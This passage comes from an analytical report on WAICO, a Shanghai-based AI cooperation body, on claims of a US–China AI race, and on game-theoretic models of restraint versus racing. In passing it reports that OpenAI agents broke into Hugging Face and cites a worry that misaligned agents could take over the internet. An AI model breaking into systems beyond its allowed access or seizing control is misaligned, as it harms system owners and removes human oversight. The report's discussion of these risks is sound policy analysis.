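| Saudi Arabia (listed by BRICS, membership unclear) | Not among the first 37 | – |

The table follows SESEC's list of signatories. Guo did not name the 38th country, so one of the absent states could have signed after early August, but at least two of India, Egypt and the UAE had not signed by 9 November.

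Six of the ten BRICS partner countries have also signed: Belarus, Cuba, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Uzbekistan and Vietnam. BRICS members and partners therefore make up 13 of the first 37 signatories. The other 24, including Pakistan, Kenya, Serbia and Algeria, have no formal tie to the group. WAICO is not the AI branch of BRICS, since its membership is different and the largest BRICS country after China has not signed.

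SESEC does not explain why India, Egypt and the UAE stayed out. Financial Express notes that in February 2026 India joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to build trusted supply chains for minerals, chips and AI infrastructure. The newspaper describes WAICO as a counterweight to Pax Silica but doesn't claim that India stayed out of WAICO because of its Pax Silica membership. India's competition with China for influence among developing countries, which also shaped the BRICS texts, is at least as plausible a reason. The UAE depends on American chips for its planned AI campus and might not want to risk losing them, but Brazil and Indonesia also have important ties to the United States and signed anyway.

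These three countries could still join later. A government may want to see how the voting rule and budget work in practice before it commits, especially when China also offers training to non-members.

### How other governments and the UN responded

UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave China its most valuable endorsement. He attended the signing and told the conference the next day that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that every nation needed a say, according to Xinhua. He had made a similar case for the UN's own Global Dialogue in Geneva ten days earlier. His support for WAICO therefore fits his general wish to include more countries, and it did not give the organization a UN mandate.

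Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership and said the organisation could become a leading international institution on AI. His country had been one of the first to sign.

The United States was quieter, and the Reuters report of the signing, published in The Straits Times, quotes no American official. The Trump administration opposes international control of AI, a position Michael Kratsios repeated at the Security Council in September, and would presumably oppose an organisation in Shanghai too.

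No G7 country became a founding member of WAICO, although Britain, France and Germany had helped found the Chinese-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2015 despite American objections. The bank offered them shares, votes and a role in financing large projects. WAICO may offer rich countries less, and their relations with China have worsened since 2015.

### Development agency, rival to the UN or instrument of influence

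To Blablová, WAICO looks mostly like an "institutionalized container" for AI work that China already does with individual countries. She thinks people may be wrong to see it mainly as a body for setting norms. The 5,000 training places and the matching platform support her reading. If she is right, it would make sense to judge WAICO like a development agency, by whether hospitals, schools and ministries in member countries end up with AI they can use and maintain.

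Others see it as a competitor to the UN. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent organisation outside the UN system and a sign of Beijing's ambition to lead on AI standards. The agreement follows the purposes of the UN Charter, but WAICO and the UN still overlap because both plan to promote capacity-building. The UN's Panel and Dialogue depend partly on voluntary contributions. If China put new money into WAICO and reduced its support for the UN's AI work, the charge of rivalry would be hard to rebut. If it paid for both, poorer countries could benefit from having two places to ask for help.

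Michael Caster, who runs the China programme at the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, makes the strongest case in the CEIAS collection that WAICO is an instrument of influence. He argues that the organisation can serve China without replacing existing forums. China can use it to bring governments together, train officials and set technical standards until Chinese approaches seem normal, and members can then promote those approaches in more influential forums. He expects the approaches to favour state control of information over human rights.

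The process Caster describes is realistic, and it isn't unique to China. The OECD has spread its members' ideas about taxation and regulation in much the same way. The content of WAICO's courses and standards would distinguish it, but it has yet to produce any. Caster also calls Serbia's membership a "wake-up call" for Europe. This is closer to bloc framing, because it treats a country's decision to join as a problem before the organisation has adopted any standards.

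Blablová expects influence to spread mainly through products. As more countries build on cheap Chinese open models, they may gradually adopt the standards that come with them. She also thinks WAICO could give China a standing group of supporters at the UN. Its 38 members would have about a fifth of the votes in the General Assembly, though they might not vote together. Brazil, Kenya and South Africa, which were among the original sponsors of the American AI resolution in 2024, have all joined WAICO. This fits Arindrajit Basu's argument, in a Carnegie essay published two months before the signing, that many developing countries want Chinese technology without choosing a side.

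In the same collection, Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis and the Brussels research institute Bruegel, questions whether China's companies can afford the strategy. Open models spread quickly because anyone can download and run them, but that also makes it hard for developers to charge much for them. Chinese companies are also cutting prices to compete with one another. If they run short of money, they could stop improving the cheap models that WAICO's members have built their services on.

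Some press coverage has gone further than the analysts. A Financial Express headline calls WAICO a "29-nation alliance to counter US AI dominance". An alliance normally commits its members to support one another against an opponent, but the published summaries of the agreement include no such commitment.

### How supporters answer

Supporters reply that existing arrangements leave out most of the world. A November commentary in Economic Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, argues that governance is fragmented, lags behind the technology, and badly under-represents developing countries. Soon after Li's proposal, Xu (2025), a commentator for CGTN, made a similar argument, presenting WAICO as a response to deepening divisions over technology.

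The complaint about representation is fair for the G7 and the OECD, where rich countries write the rules, but weaker for the UN, where every government has a vote and 170 countries sent representatives to the first Global Dialogue. Developing countries lack computing power, money and specialists more than they lack forums, so the case for WAICO is better when supporters base it on practical help. Fragmentation can also count against WAICO, which adds another forum to those that small foreign ministries already struggle to follow.

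Supporters also point to WAICO's size. SESEC cites an estimate from a Chinese exchange centre that the first 37 members cover nearly half of the world's land and population. China and Russia account for a large part of both, so the figure is a poor measure of how widely WAICO appeals. CGTN's *Does AI Governance Need a “Circle of Friends”?* (2026) includes favourable comments from foreign experts, but the state broadcaster chose whom to ask. Brazil, Kenya and Indonesia's decisions to sign are better evidence, because these governments have other partners and could have declined.

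Some Chinese academics have also considered a role for the United States. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), a podcast from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, covers whether Americans see WAICO as a geopolitical tool or a public good, and what the United States and China could do together within it. As an observer, the United States could take part in a working group on testing, for example, without accepting the Council's decisions as a member.

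## The claim that the United States and China are in an AI race

American fear of losing an AI race to China dates from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, traces how technology companies, military contractors and officials then took up the idea of a race. By 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

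If the United States and China are in an AI race and the winner would dominate the loser, the United States has good reason to distrust any agreement that slows American AI labs. If they are not in a race, the United States may be rejecting agreements that would do it little harm.

### The case for a race, as its proponents made it in 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the most detailed version of this claim in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his *Situational Awareness* series. He argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, would do decades of military research in a few years. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 292 people while killing at least 20,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in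 superintelligence could be as decisive, and might even let the leader find and destroy a rival's nuclear submarines.

He expects China to be a serious competitor once its leaders take AGI seriously. In the previous decade China had added about as much electricity capacity as the whole United States has, so it could probably build the largest data centres faster. He thinks it could steal whatever else it needed, because security at American laboratories is very poor.

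Aschenbrenner thinks developers might need to stop for six months at a critical point to make sure they can control their systems. A country could do this without losing its lead if it were two years ahead, but not if it were only two months ahead. He nevertheless calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of weapons, so a country that secretly built a few more would have gained little. With AI, a country whose secret programme got a few months ahead might gain a decisive advantage. He would offer China a deal only once an American victory was clear. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

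Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a similar plan, an "entente strategy", in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, develop AI quickly and deny its adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use military superiority as a stick and, as a carrot, offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy, much as the American "Atoms for Peace" programme offered civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. As more countries joined, the remaining opponents would become isolated and eventually find it better to stop competing. Amodei called this his "current guess" at the best approach and hoped it might lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently ahead.

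Critics doubt that the lead would be worth so much. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. They also cite analysts who expect espionage to make any advantage brief. Aschenbrenner agrees that China could catch up by stealing the technology, which is why he wants strict security at the laboratories. Rendall and colleagues add that a country could reach superintelligence first and then lose control of it, in which case nobody would win. Aschenbrenner answers that a long lead gives the leader time to solve the control problem. That works only if the leader slows down when it needs to, which will be very hard for a government that believes a few months could decide everything.

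### The US AI Action Plan and the race for market share

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 made the race official policy. Its first sentence describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, according to the text reproduced in *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary by researchers at the Center for a New American Security in Washington. The next sentence predicts that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. A country builds an ecosystem by getting other people to use its chips, models and software, so this contest differs from the one Aschenbrenner described.

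| | Race to a decisive capability | Race for market share |
|---|---|---|
| What the winner gains | Military and economic dominance | Sales, influence over standards, leverage over users |
| How it ends | One country reaches superintelligence first | It has no obvious end |
| Chip exports to China | Block them | Allow some, so that China keeps relying on American chips |
| Advocates | Aschenbrenner; Amodei in 2024 | White House advisers David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan; Nvidia |

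Krishnan has dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction". *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach 2025) quotes him describing a contest between two "AI stacks", or complete sets of chips, models and software, in which Washington wants as many people as possible to use American models on American hardware. David Sacks, then the White House's lead AI official, said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) describes the Action Plan's support for open models as partly a response to Chinese ones such as Qwen and DeepSeek, which appeal to countries that want more control over their technology than a contract with an American supplier would give them.

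American policy has mixed two ideas of the race. Letting Nvidia sell H20 chips to China in 2025 suited a race for market share, while the export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026 suited a race to a decisive capability. President Trump's remark in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins" fits either. The difference matters for cooperation because companies that compete for customers can still agree on safety standards, as aircraft makers do, but a government that expects the winner to have power over the loser will be much more reluctant to accept limits.

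The plan also has a section headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, an analysis by the American law firm Steptoe, explains that the administration dislikes much of what these bodies produce, including "burdensome regulations" and "vague ‘codes of conduct’". But it wants American officials to take an active part because it believes China may fill the gap if the United States stays away. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* welcomed that aim but found the plan's tone towards partner countries somewhat antagonistic.

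This section is partly bloc framing, since its heading is directed against Chinese influence as such. But its complaints about regulation and codes of conduct would apply equally to European proposals, and Chatham House notes that the bodies concerned include the OECD, which China does not belong to. Washington has also not consistently followed its own advice. In February 2026 it voted against appointing the UN's Scientific Panel on AI, while China voted with the majority. Three months earlier, Werbach had predicted that American hostility to global governance would increase China's influence in international organisations.

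### Whether China is racing

China wants to be a leader in AI. It set the 2030 goal publicly, and Werbach quotes Xi Jinping telling the country to "take the lead and win advantages". The Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, describes two military policies that support the race narrative. For over a decade, the Chinese armed forces have followed a doctrine of "intelligentization" (building AI and related technologies into warfare). Under "civil-military fusion", the state also directs civilian innovation towards defence.

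It is much less certain that China is racing towards AGI. Its main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative of 2025, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The initiative aims to get AI into ordinary use across the economy, partly to cope with an ageing and shrinking workforce. China's planning ministry has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which changed every industry but gave no country permanent control over the others. The five-year plan of March 2026 does promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but in cautious terms and without choosing a method. Rendall and colleagues also conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

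The leaders of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said that they want to build AGI, so Chinese companies' goals support the race narrative more than state plans do. But these companies have far fewer resources than their American rivals. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* cites Stanford University figures that put private investment in AI in 2025 at nearly $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed funding, so the real gap is smaller than 23 to 1, but nobody has shown that state funds close it. Several prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models lead to AGI and think it would require a system with a body that can act in the physical world.

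Transformer adds that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise control of the country's computing power, a step the article describes as necessary for a serious state-led AGI project. This is decent evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project. It is weaker evidence about whether Chinese companies are pursuing AGI, because American laboratories have done so for years without a government programme of that kind.

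Chinese models have also stayed close to American ones despite the difference in funding. In January 2025 DeepSeek released r1, which the American legal site Lawfare judged equal to recent American reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. By September 2026 many users were moving from expensive American models to cheaper Chinese ones such as Kimi K3, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Those users may have accepted lower quality for a lower price, so the shift shows only that the gap is small enough for many buyers to ignore. In the race for market share, that matters more than whether China has caught up with the best American systems. Amodei also accuses Chinese laboratories of "distillation", or training their models on Claude's answers. If they rely on it heavily, they can follow American companies closely but would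 need something else to overtake them.

The market-share version of the claim is therefore largely accurate, but the decisive-capability version depends on guesses about what superintelligence could do and what China's leaders will want. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long, for a better model to give it military domination.

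### Who promotes the race narrative, and what they gain

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at the University of Cambridge, is the most prominent critic of the race narrative. He calls the idea of a race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". He and three co-authors, one of whom wrote the Transformer article, argue in a paper that American companies spread the narrative to get policies they wanted.

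Military contractors have used China to argue for more defence spending. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The day after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, he declared in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022, and the software company Palantir, whose chief executive makes similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

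Other companies have cited competition with China to oppose regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition could make the United States fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that a bill requiring safety tests on powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". A political fund started by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman has since raised over $100 million to support pro-AI candidates and to oppose policies it thinks would help China.

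OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan to support requests that included looser copyright rules for training data. Transformer also repeats a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman told intelligence officials China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later decided this was a sales pitch. Another Lawfare article noted at the time that Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment fund based on his ideas when he published them. The fund now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

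Anthropic and Nvidia both use the race to argue for opposing policies. Anthropic wants tighter limits on chip sales to China, while Nvidia wants to sell more chips and says that this is how America "wins". Their positions support what Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the research institute New America, told Transformer, that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

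The critics have funders too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation that works on catastrophic risks and also funds the centre where the article's author is a resident journalist. The foundation also funded CSET and RAND, two research organisations that the article lists among those that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's approach to the race. It once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links to Anthropic. Its interest in AI safety could incline authors it supports to favour cooperation. But the article criticises several organisations that received the foundation's money, so the funding is not enough reason to dismiss the argument.

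The American fears of 2017 began with a real Chinese plan, which weakens the critics' account of where the race story came from. Silicon Valley companies exaggerated and redirected a concern that had some basis.

Proponents can also reply that a claim may be both profitable and true, and Transformer accepts that some of them sincerely believe it. Anthropic argues in a paper on American and Chinese AI in 2028 that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules, and that whether democracies keep their large advantage in computing power depends on them. The Center for American Progress (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026, "We can’t pause. You can’t, because the Chinese won’t pause." He gave no evidence about what China would do if the United States proposed a joint pause.

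Aschenbrenner has a better reply. He wrote that he did not know the Chinese leadership's intentions, but that the United States should prepare for a full Chinese effort anyway because Beijing would change its mind as AI became more powerful. The absence of AGI from a 2025 Chinese strategy cannot refute a prediction about what China will do later, but it does suggest that China's leaders were in no hurry more than a year after he wrote.

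### Hegemony, clubs and the Chinese version of two camps

Chinese officials usually reject the word "race", but state media also divide the world into opposing sides. After Amodei called in September 2026 for slower AI development, the state-backed newspaper Global Times described his essay as a "Cold War playbook". Its editorial claimed that his real aims were to hold back China's AI, preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" and exclude China from global governance, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. China Daily compared the American companies' plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

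The criticism is partly fair. Amodei urged Washington to tighten chip controls on China in the same essay, and only companies from democratic countries would take part in the second of his three steps. Tegmark reports in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, a criticism of the 2024 strategy, that some people in American and allied circles also called it "hegemony" in private, while others called it "crush China". But when the Global Times accuses Amodei of exclusion, it leaves out his third step, in which democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The editorial judges his proposal by the motives it assumes he is hiding, much as American critics often judge Chinese proposals.

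A paper from the Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute, a Chinese organisation, argues that AI governance faces "two divergent paths", according to a summary in China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*. It describes China's path as multilateral and open, with WAICO at its centre, and America's as consisting of export controls, exclusive small groups and technology blocs. The institute says the two differ in philosophy and world order, not just regulatory style.

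The comparison is lopsided because it sets China's stated ideals beside America's most restrictive policies and leaves out China's limits on rare-earth exports and its censorship rules for AI. The institute says Chinese companies release open models without geopolitical conditions but treats American open models as a way to lock in users, although companies in both countries may release models for much the same commercial reasons. It also dates the US Action Plan to July 2026 instead of July 2025. It says WAICO has a dedicated fund for training and computing infrastructure, but the summaries from SESEC and the Chinese foreign ministry do not explain the organisation's finances.

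Even so, the institute lists six areas where the two countries could still work together, beginning with AI that could help make biological weapons and with autonomous lethal weapons. China Daily also ended by calling for cooperation where neither country can manage the consequences alone. By contrast, Aschenbrenner and Amodei both wrote in 2024 of reaching agreement with China after an American or democratic victory. It is easier for Chinese authors to sound generous, however, because calls for openness and shared rules suit the country that is trying to catch up.

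In *Beyond the AI Race*, the Tsinghua University scholar Xiao criticizes the race narrative without talking about hegemony. She blames no single country and describes race language as common to "bilateral discourse". She accepts that competition will continue and wants the two governments to handle shared risks separately from it. Her essay is closer in substance to Samm Sacks's criticism than to the Global Times editorial, which is a reason not to treat Chinese opinion on the subject as uniform.

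### The attacks on Senator Sanders

In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists and called for more international cooperation on regulating AI. According to Transformer, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, claimed that Chinese propaganda was trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it". Meta, which builds data centres, funds Kelly's group. Bessent wrote on X that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard".

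The quoted attacks are about whom Sanders sat beside and whom his views might please. They do not address two questions a critic could reasonably have asked: whether the scientists were free to disagree with their government, and whether China would keep to a rule it supported. Bessent's remark would also rule out a standard written in London or Tokyo, so it is better described as a claim to American primacy than as a complaint about China.

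Transformer treats the episode as a sign that the race narrative is damaging cooperation. The episode does show that an American politician can suffer politically for publicly discussing AI safety with Chinese experts. But within about a week, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent himself leading the American side. An administration can evidently attack such contacts in public while planning its own, perhaps because a hawkish reputation protects it from the same accusation.

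### What changed in Amodei's position

Amodei is the best example of someone who has changed position, though by less than the headlines suggested. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wants AI companies to slow down so that safety work can keep up. His three steps are outside evaluators working inside each company, common standards and limits on pace among companies in democracies, and global coordination. In the last step, the United States and its allies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible" while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

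He gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed: AI systems had begun to contribute heavily to building their successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Neither reason has much to do with China. He had concluded that the technology was more dangerous than he had thought, not that Beijing was more trustworthy.

Amodei's view of China itself has changed little. He told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China", a remark that Shultz (2026) mocks in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. He still wants export controls, and he argues that the United States could keep its lead under a coordinated slowdown. Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, objected in a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, that Amodei could hardly expect China to negotiate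 after describing it as a "grave danger" and "militarily existential". Falcucci thought the case for export controls might be sound, but wanted Amodei to say more about what both countries stood to lose.

Amodei's 2026 proposal differs from the 2024 entente strategy mainly in the order of events. Under the entente strategy, democracies would first gain a clear advantage and then offer their opponents a bargain from a position of strength. In 2026 Amodei writes that his steps need not happen strictly in sequence, so governments could approach Beijing before anyone had won. If his own forecast is right, they have little alternative, because he worries that a group of misaligned agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, and no coalition is likely to build a decisive lead over China in that time.

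## How hostile framing could reduce cooperation

The race narrative could do harm even if nobody is racing. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) assesses the risks of both the narrative and an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and a higher chance of conflict. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) argues that a race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", also makes cooperation between research groups and companies less likely.

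Officials rarely change policy because of wording alone, so the claim that hostile framing reduces cooperation between governments needs a mechanism. Hostile framing could make each government doubt that the other will hold back, or make winning seem more valuable. It could also make proposing talks politically risky and weaken regulation at home. An objection to one of these arguments may not apply to the others.

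### Doubts about the other side's restraint

Suppose the US and China are considering a rule that laboratories must pause training when a model shows dangerous abilities. Neither country falls behind if both comply, but a country that complies alone does, so each government has to guess whether the other would comply.

Hostile language can make each side less confident that the other would keep an agreement. American officials who hear for years that China wants to dominate will expect it to cheat, and Chinese officials who read that the United States seeks "global dominance" will expect the same of Washington. Chinese statements also give Americans grounds for doubt. In 2018 Xi Jinping told officials to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies, and in 2025 the computer scientist Gao Wen described AI in the People's Daily as the "strategic commanding height for competition among major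 powers". Abiri (2025) quotes both men in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* and argues that a race mindset makes each power fear that binding limits will restrain it more than its rival. American officials have rejected a global pause, arguing that authoritarian competitors would ignore it.

Rendall and colleagues point out that a race also encourages secrecy. Each government then knows less about what the other is doing and has to rely more on what it already believes.

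*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a role-playing game in which participants played governments and AI companies. The players usually split into blocs along national lines. Even when they agreed to slow down and focus on safety, they found it hard to trust one another and often deceived each other. These findings are based on the organisers' recollections, and the organisers did not compare hostile with friendly framing. Players may also have competed because the game was about a race.

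### The value of winning

A government might race even against a rival it trusted if the prize were large enough. An article from Australia's Lowy Institute contrasts this with an ordinary market, where nobody would build a product with a 50 percent chance of exploding. In a winner-takes-all contest, everyone shares the risk of catastrophe but only the winner gets the prize, so a government may decide to ignore the risk.

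Some American officials talk this way. Vice President JD Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", as quoted in Lawfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose goals differ somewhat from what people intended. An official who accepts both statements has little reason to want a pause, whatever China promises.

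### An illustrative game

A simple game shows how trust and the prize interact. Each government chooses to restrain its laboratories or to race, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the payoffs to one government, and the other faces the same payoffs. The numbers are invented, and only their relative size matters.

| | The other side restrains | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
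| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Each government does best if both restrain, but a government that restrains alone gets nothing, so racing is the safer choice. If the other side restrains with probability *p*, restraint yields 4*p* on average and racing yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is therefore at least as good as racing when *p* is at least 2/3.

Whether a small loss of trust changes a government's policy can therefore depend on how much trust it had to begin with. If hostile speeches cut its confidence from 70 to 60 percent, it switches from restraint to racing, although nobody's interests have changed. A drop from 95 to 85 percent would not change its choice.

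If officials come to believe that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, the expected value of racing becomes 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* expected from restraint at any probability. Even a government certain of its rival's restraint would race, because it would get 5 instead of 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race.

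In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) attribute this second version to people who favour racing. They reply that these people may overestimate the benefits of racing, and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. Much of the dispute over the race narrative is thus about whether the payoff for racing alone is closer to 3 or to 5.

Verification can help because, if inspectors discover a breach early, the side that restrained can resume work before it falls far behind. Restraining alone might then have a payoff of 1 instead of 0. With the original prize of 3, this lowers the necessary probability to 1/2. With a prize of 5, racing is still better at any probability, so this change alone does not help.

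Inspectors can also reduce the prize for racing alone. Suppose they catch half of all breaches early enough for the other side to start racing too, and each side then gets 2. If the prize for an uncaught breach is 5, racing alone now yields 3.5 on average and restraining alone yields 1. Restraint becomes worthwhile again when the probability that the other side will also restrain itself reaches 2/3.

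| Payoffs | Probability of the other side's restraint needed |
|---|---|
| Original | 2/3 |
| Racing alone pays 3.5 | 4/5 |
| Racing alone pays 5 | None is high enough |
| Restraining alone pays 1 | 1/2 |
| Racing alone pays 5, but inspectors catch half of all breaches early | 2/3 |

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) supports the point about early discovery with a more elaborate model, in which developers can sustain restraint in more circumstances when outsiders learn of a breach quickly, for example through evaluators working inside companies. But if there is any delay in detection, everyone racing is also a stable outcome, so inspection does not guarantee restraint.

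### Enmity in "Racing to the precipice"

The game leaves out how careful a racing developer would be. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes this in a model where several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and can gain speed by skimping on safety. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. If the winning team chose 0, disaster is certain, and if it chose 1, disaster is impossible. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first.

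Enmity, written *e*, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. A team gets 1 if it builds the AI safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds it safely. A team with enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory no better than a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model for companies, suggests that enmity might be low because coming first may bring only a modest advantage, or because a disaster might damage the wider economy that every company depends on.

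The effect on risk is easiest to see when all the teams know one another's capabilities. Suppose the leading team is ahead by *Δ* and chooses safety level *s*. The runner-up can overtake it by choosing a level just below *s* − *Δ*, for an expected payoff of about *s* − *Δ*. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up does better by overtaking when *s* is greater than *Δ*/*e*, so the leader can't choose a safety level above *Δ*/*e* without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − *Δ*/*e*, or zero if the lead is at least as large as the enmity *e*.

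With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader can stay ahead with a safety level of up to 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. If enmity doubles to 0.8, the maximum safety level falls to 0.25 and the risk rises to 75 percent. This happens because the runner-up will accept more danger to avoid losing and the leader has to match it, even though nobody's technical ability has changed.

In the model, enmity is closest to what hostile framing might produce. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials in an AI race could reason like those who said "Better dead than Red" in the Cold War. Such reasoning would put enmity at 1 or higher. An agreement could reduce enmity by limiting what the loser would suffer. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to see guarantees of autonomy for both democratic and non-democratic governments as critical to a good outcome in their games.

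The model also supports part of the case for racing, because a longer lead makes disaster less likely. If export controls doubled the American lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but also doubled enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the risk would stay at 50 percent. A supporter of export controls could argue that they lengthen the lead by more than they raise enmity. The model cannot settle that, because enmity is an input and the model does not specify whether speeches, policies or real conflicts of interest determine it.

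Armstrong and colleagues also found that more information increases the danger, because a team that knows it is slightly behind knows how much safety it must give up to catch up. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) likewise took more unsafe options when they were behind. Inspections could build trust by confirming that both sides are following the safety rules, but if they also reveal who is ahead, they might give the side that is behind a reason to abandon the rules.

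### The political cost of proposing talks

Cooperation between governments depends on individuals who are willing to propose it, and hostile framing can make those people look disloyal. The attacks on Bernie Sanders after his panel with Chinese scientists illustrate this. If fewer people propose cooperation, leaders may never seriously consider it, even when it would serve their interests.

The best-known Chinese example comes from Samm Sacks of New America, who was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in July 2025 when the United States released its AI Action Plan. The plan opens with a line about a race for global dominance. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan made things very hard for people in China advocating safety guardrails. This is plausible, because an official who proposes slowing Chinese laboratories has to explain why China should hold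 back when the United States has announced that it won't.

This is weak evidence, though, because it is a second-hand account of a remark by one unnamed person, who may have wanted an American visitor to take a criticism back to the United States. The American plan evidently did not silence safety advocates, since several spoke publicly at the same conference. It may still have weakened their arguments in the private meetings where officials decide what laboratories must do, but outsiders can't observe those meetings.

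### Weaker regulation at home

Hostile framing can also affect cooperation through domestic law. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that each extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing in 2025, said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". That year the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but it did not become law. Supporters of the ban warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China.

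Abiri sees a similar but narrower pattern in China. In July 2023 Chinese regulators dropped a blanket licensing requirement from their draft rules on generative AI, while keeping political content controls and security assessments. He admits the evidence is more circumstantial for China, because Beijing's internal deliberations are opaque. The regulators may have wanted faster economic growth and given little thought to the United States.

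International cooperation depends on domestic regulation because a government can't credibly promise other countries what it can't enforce at home. If the US government had no legal power to stop a company from training a dangerous model, its promise to China that American laboratories would pause would depend on those companies' goodwill. Chinese officials would have good reason to doubt that promise, and American officials would have the same reason to doubt a Chinese promise if China's government lacked that power. Governments that don't require safety tests also have fewer results to share with each other.

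Abiri argues that the sacrifice makes little sense even for a government that wants to win. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from different models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. If leads last only months, moving faster gains a government little. But these are old figures for public chatbots, and they don't refute Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of a few months could be decisive once AI is far more capable.

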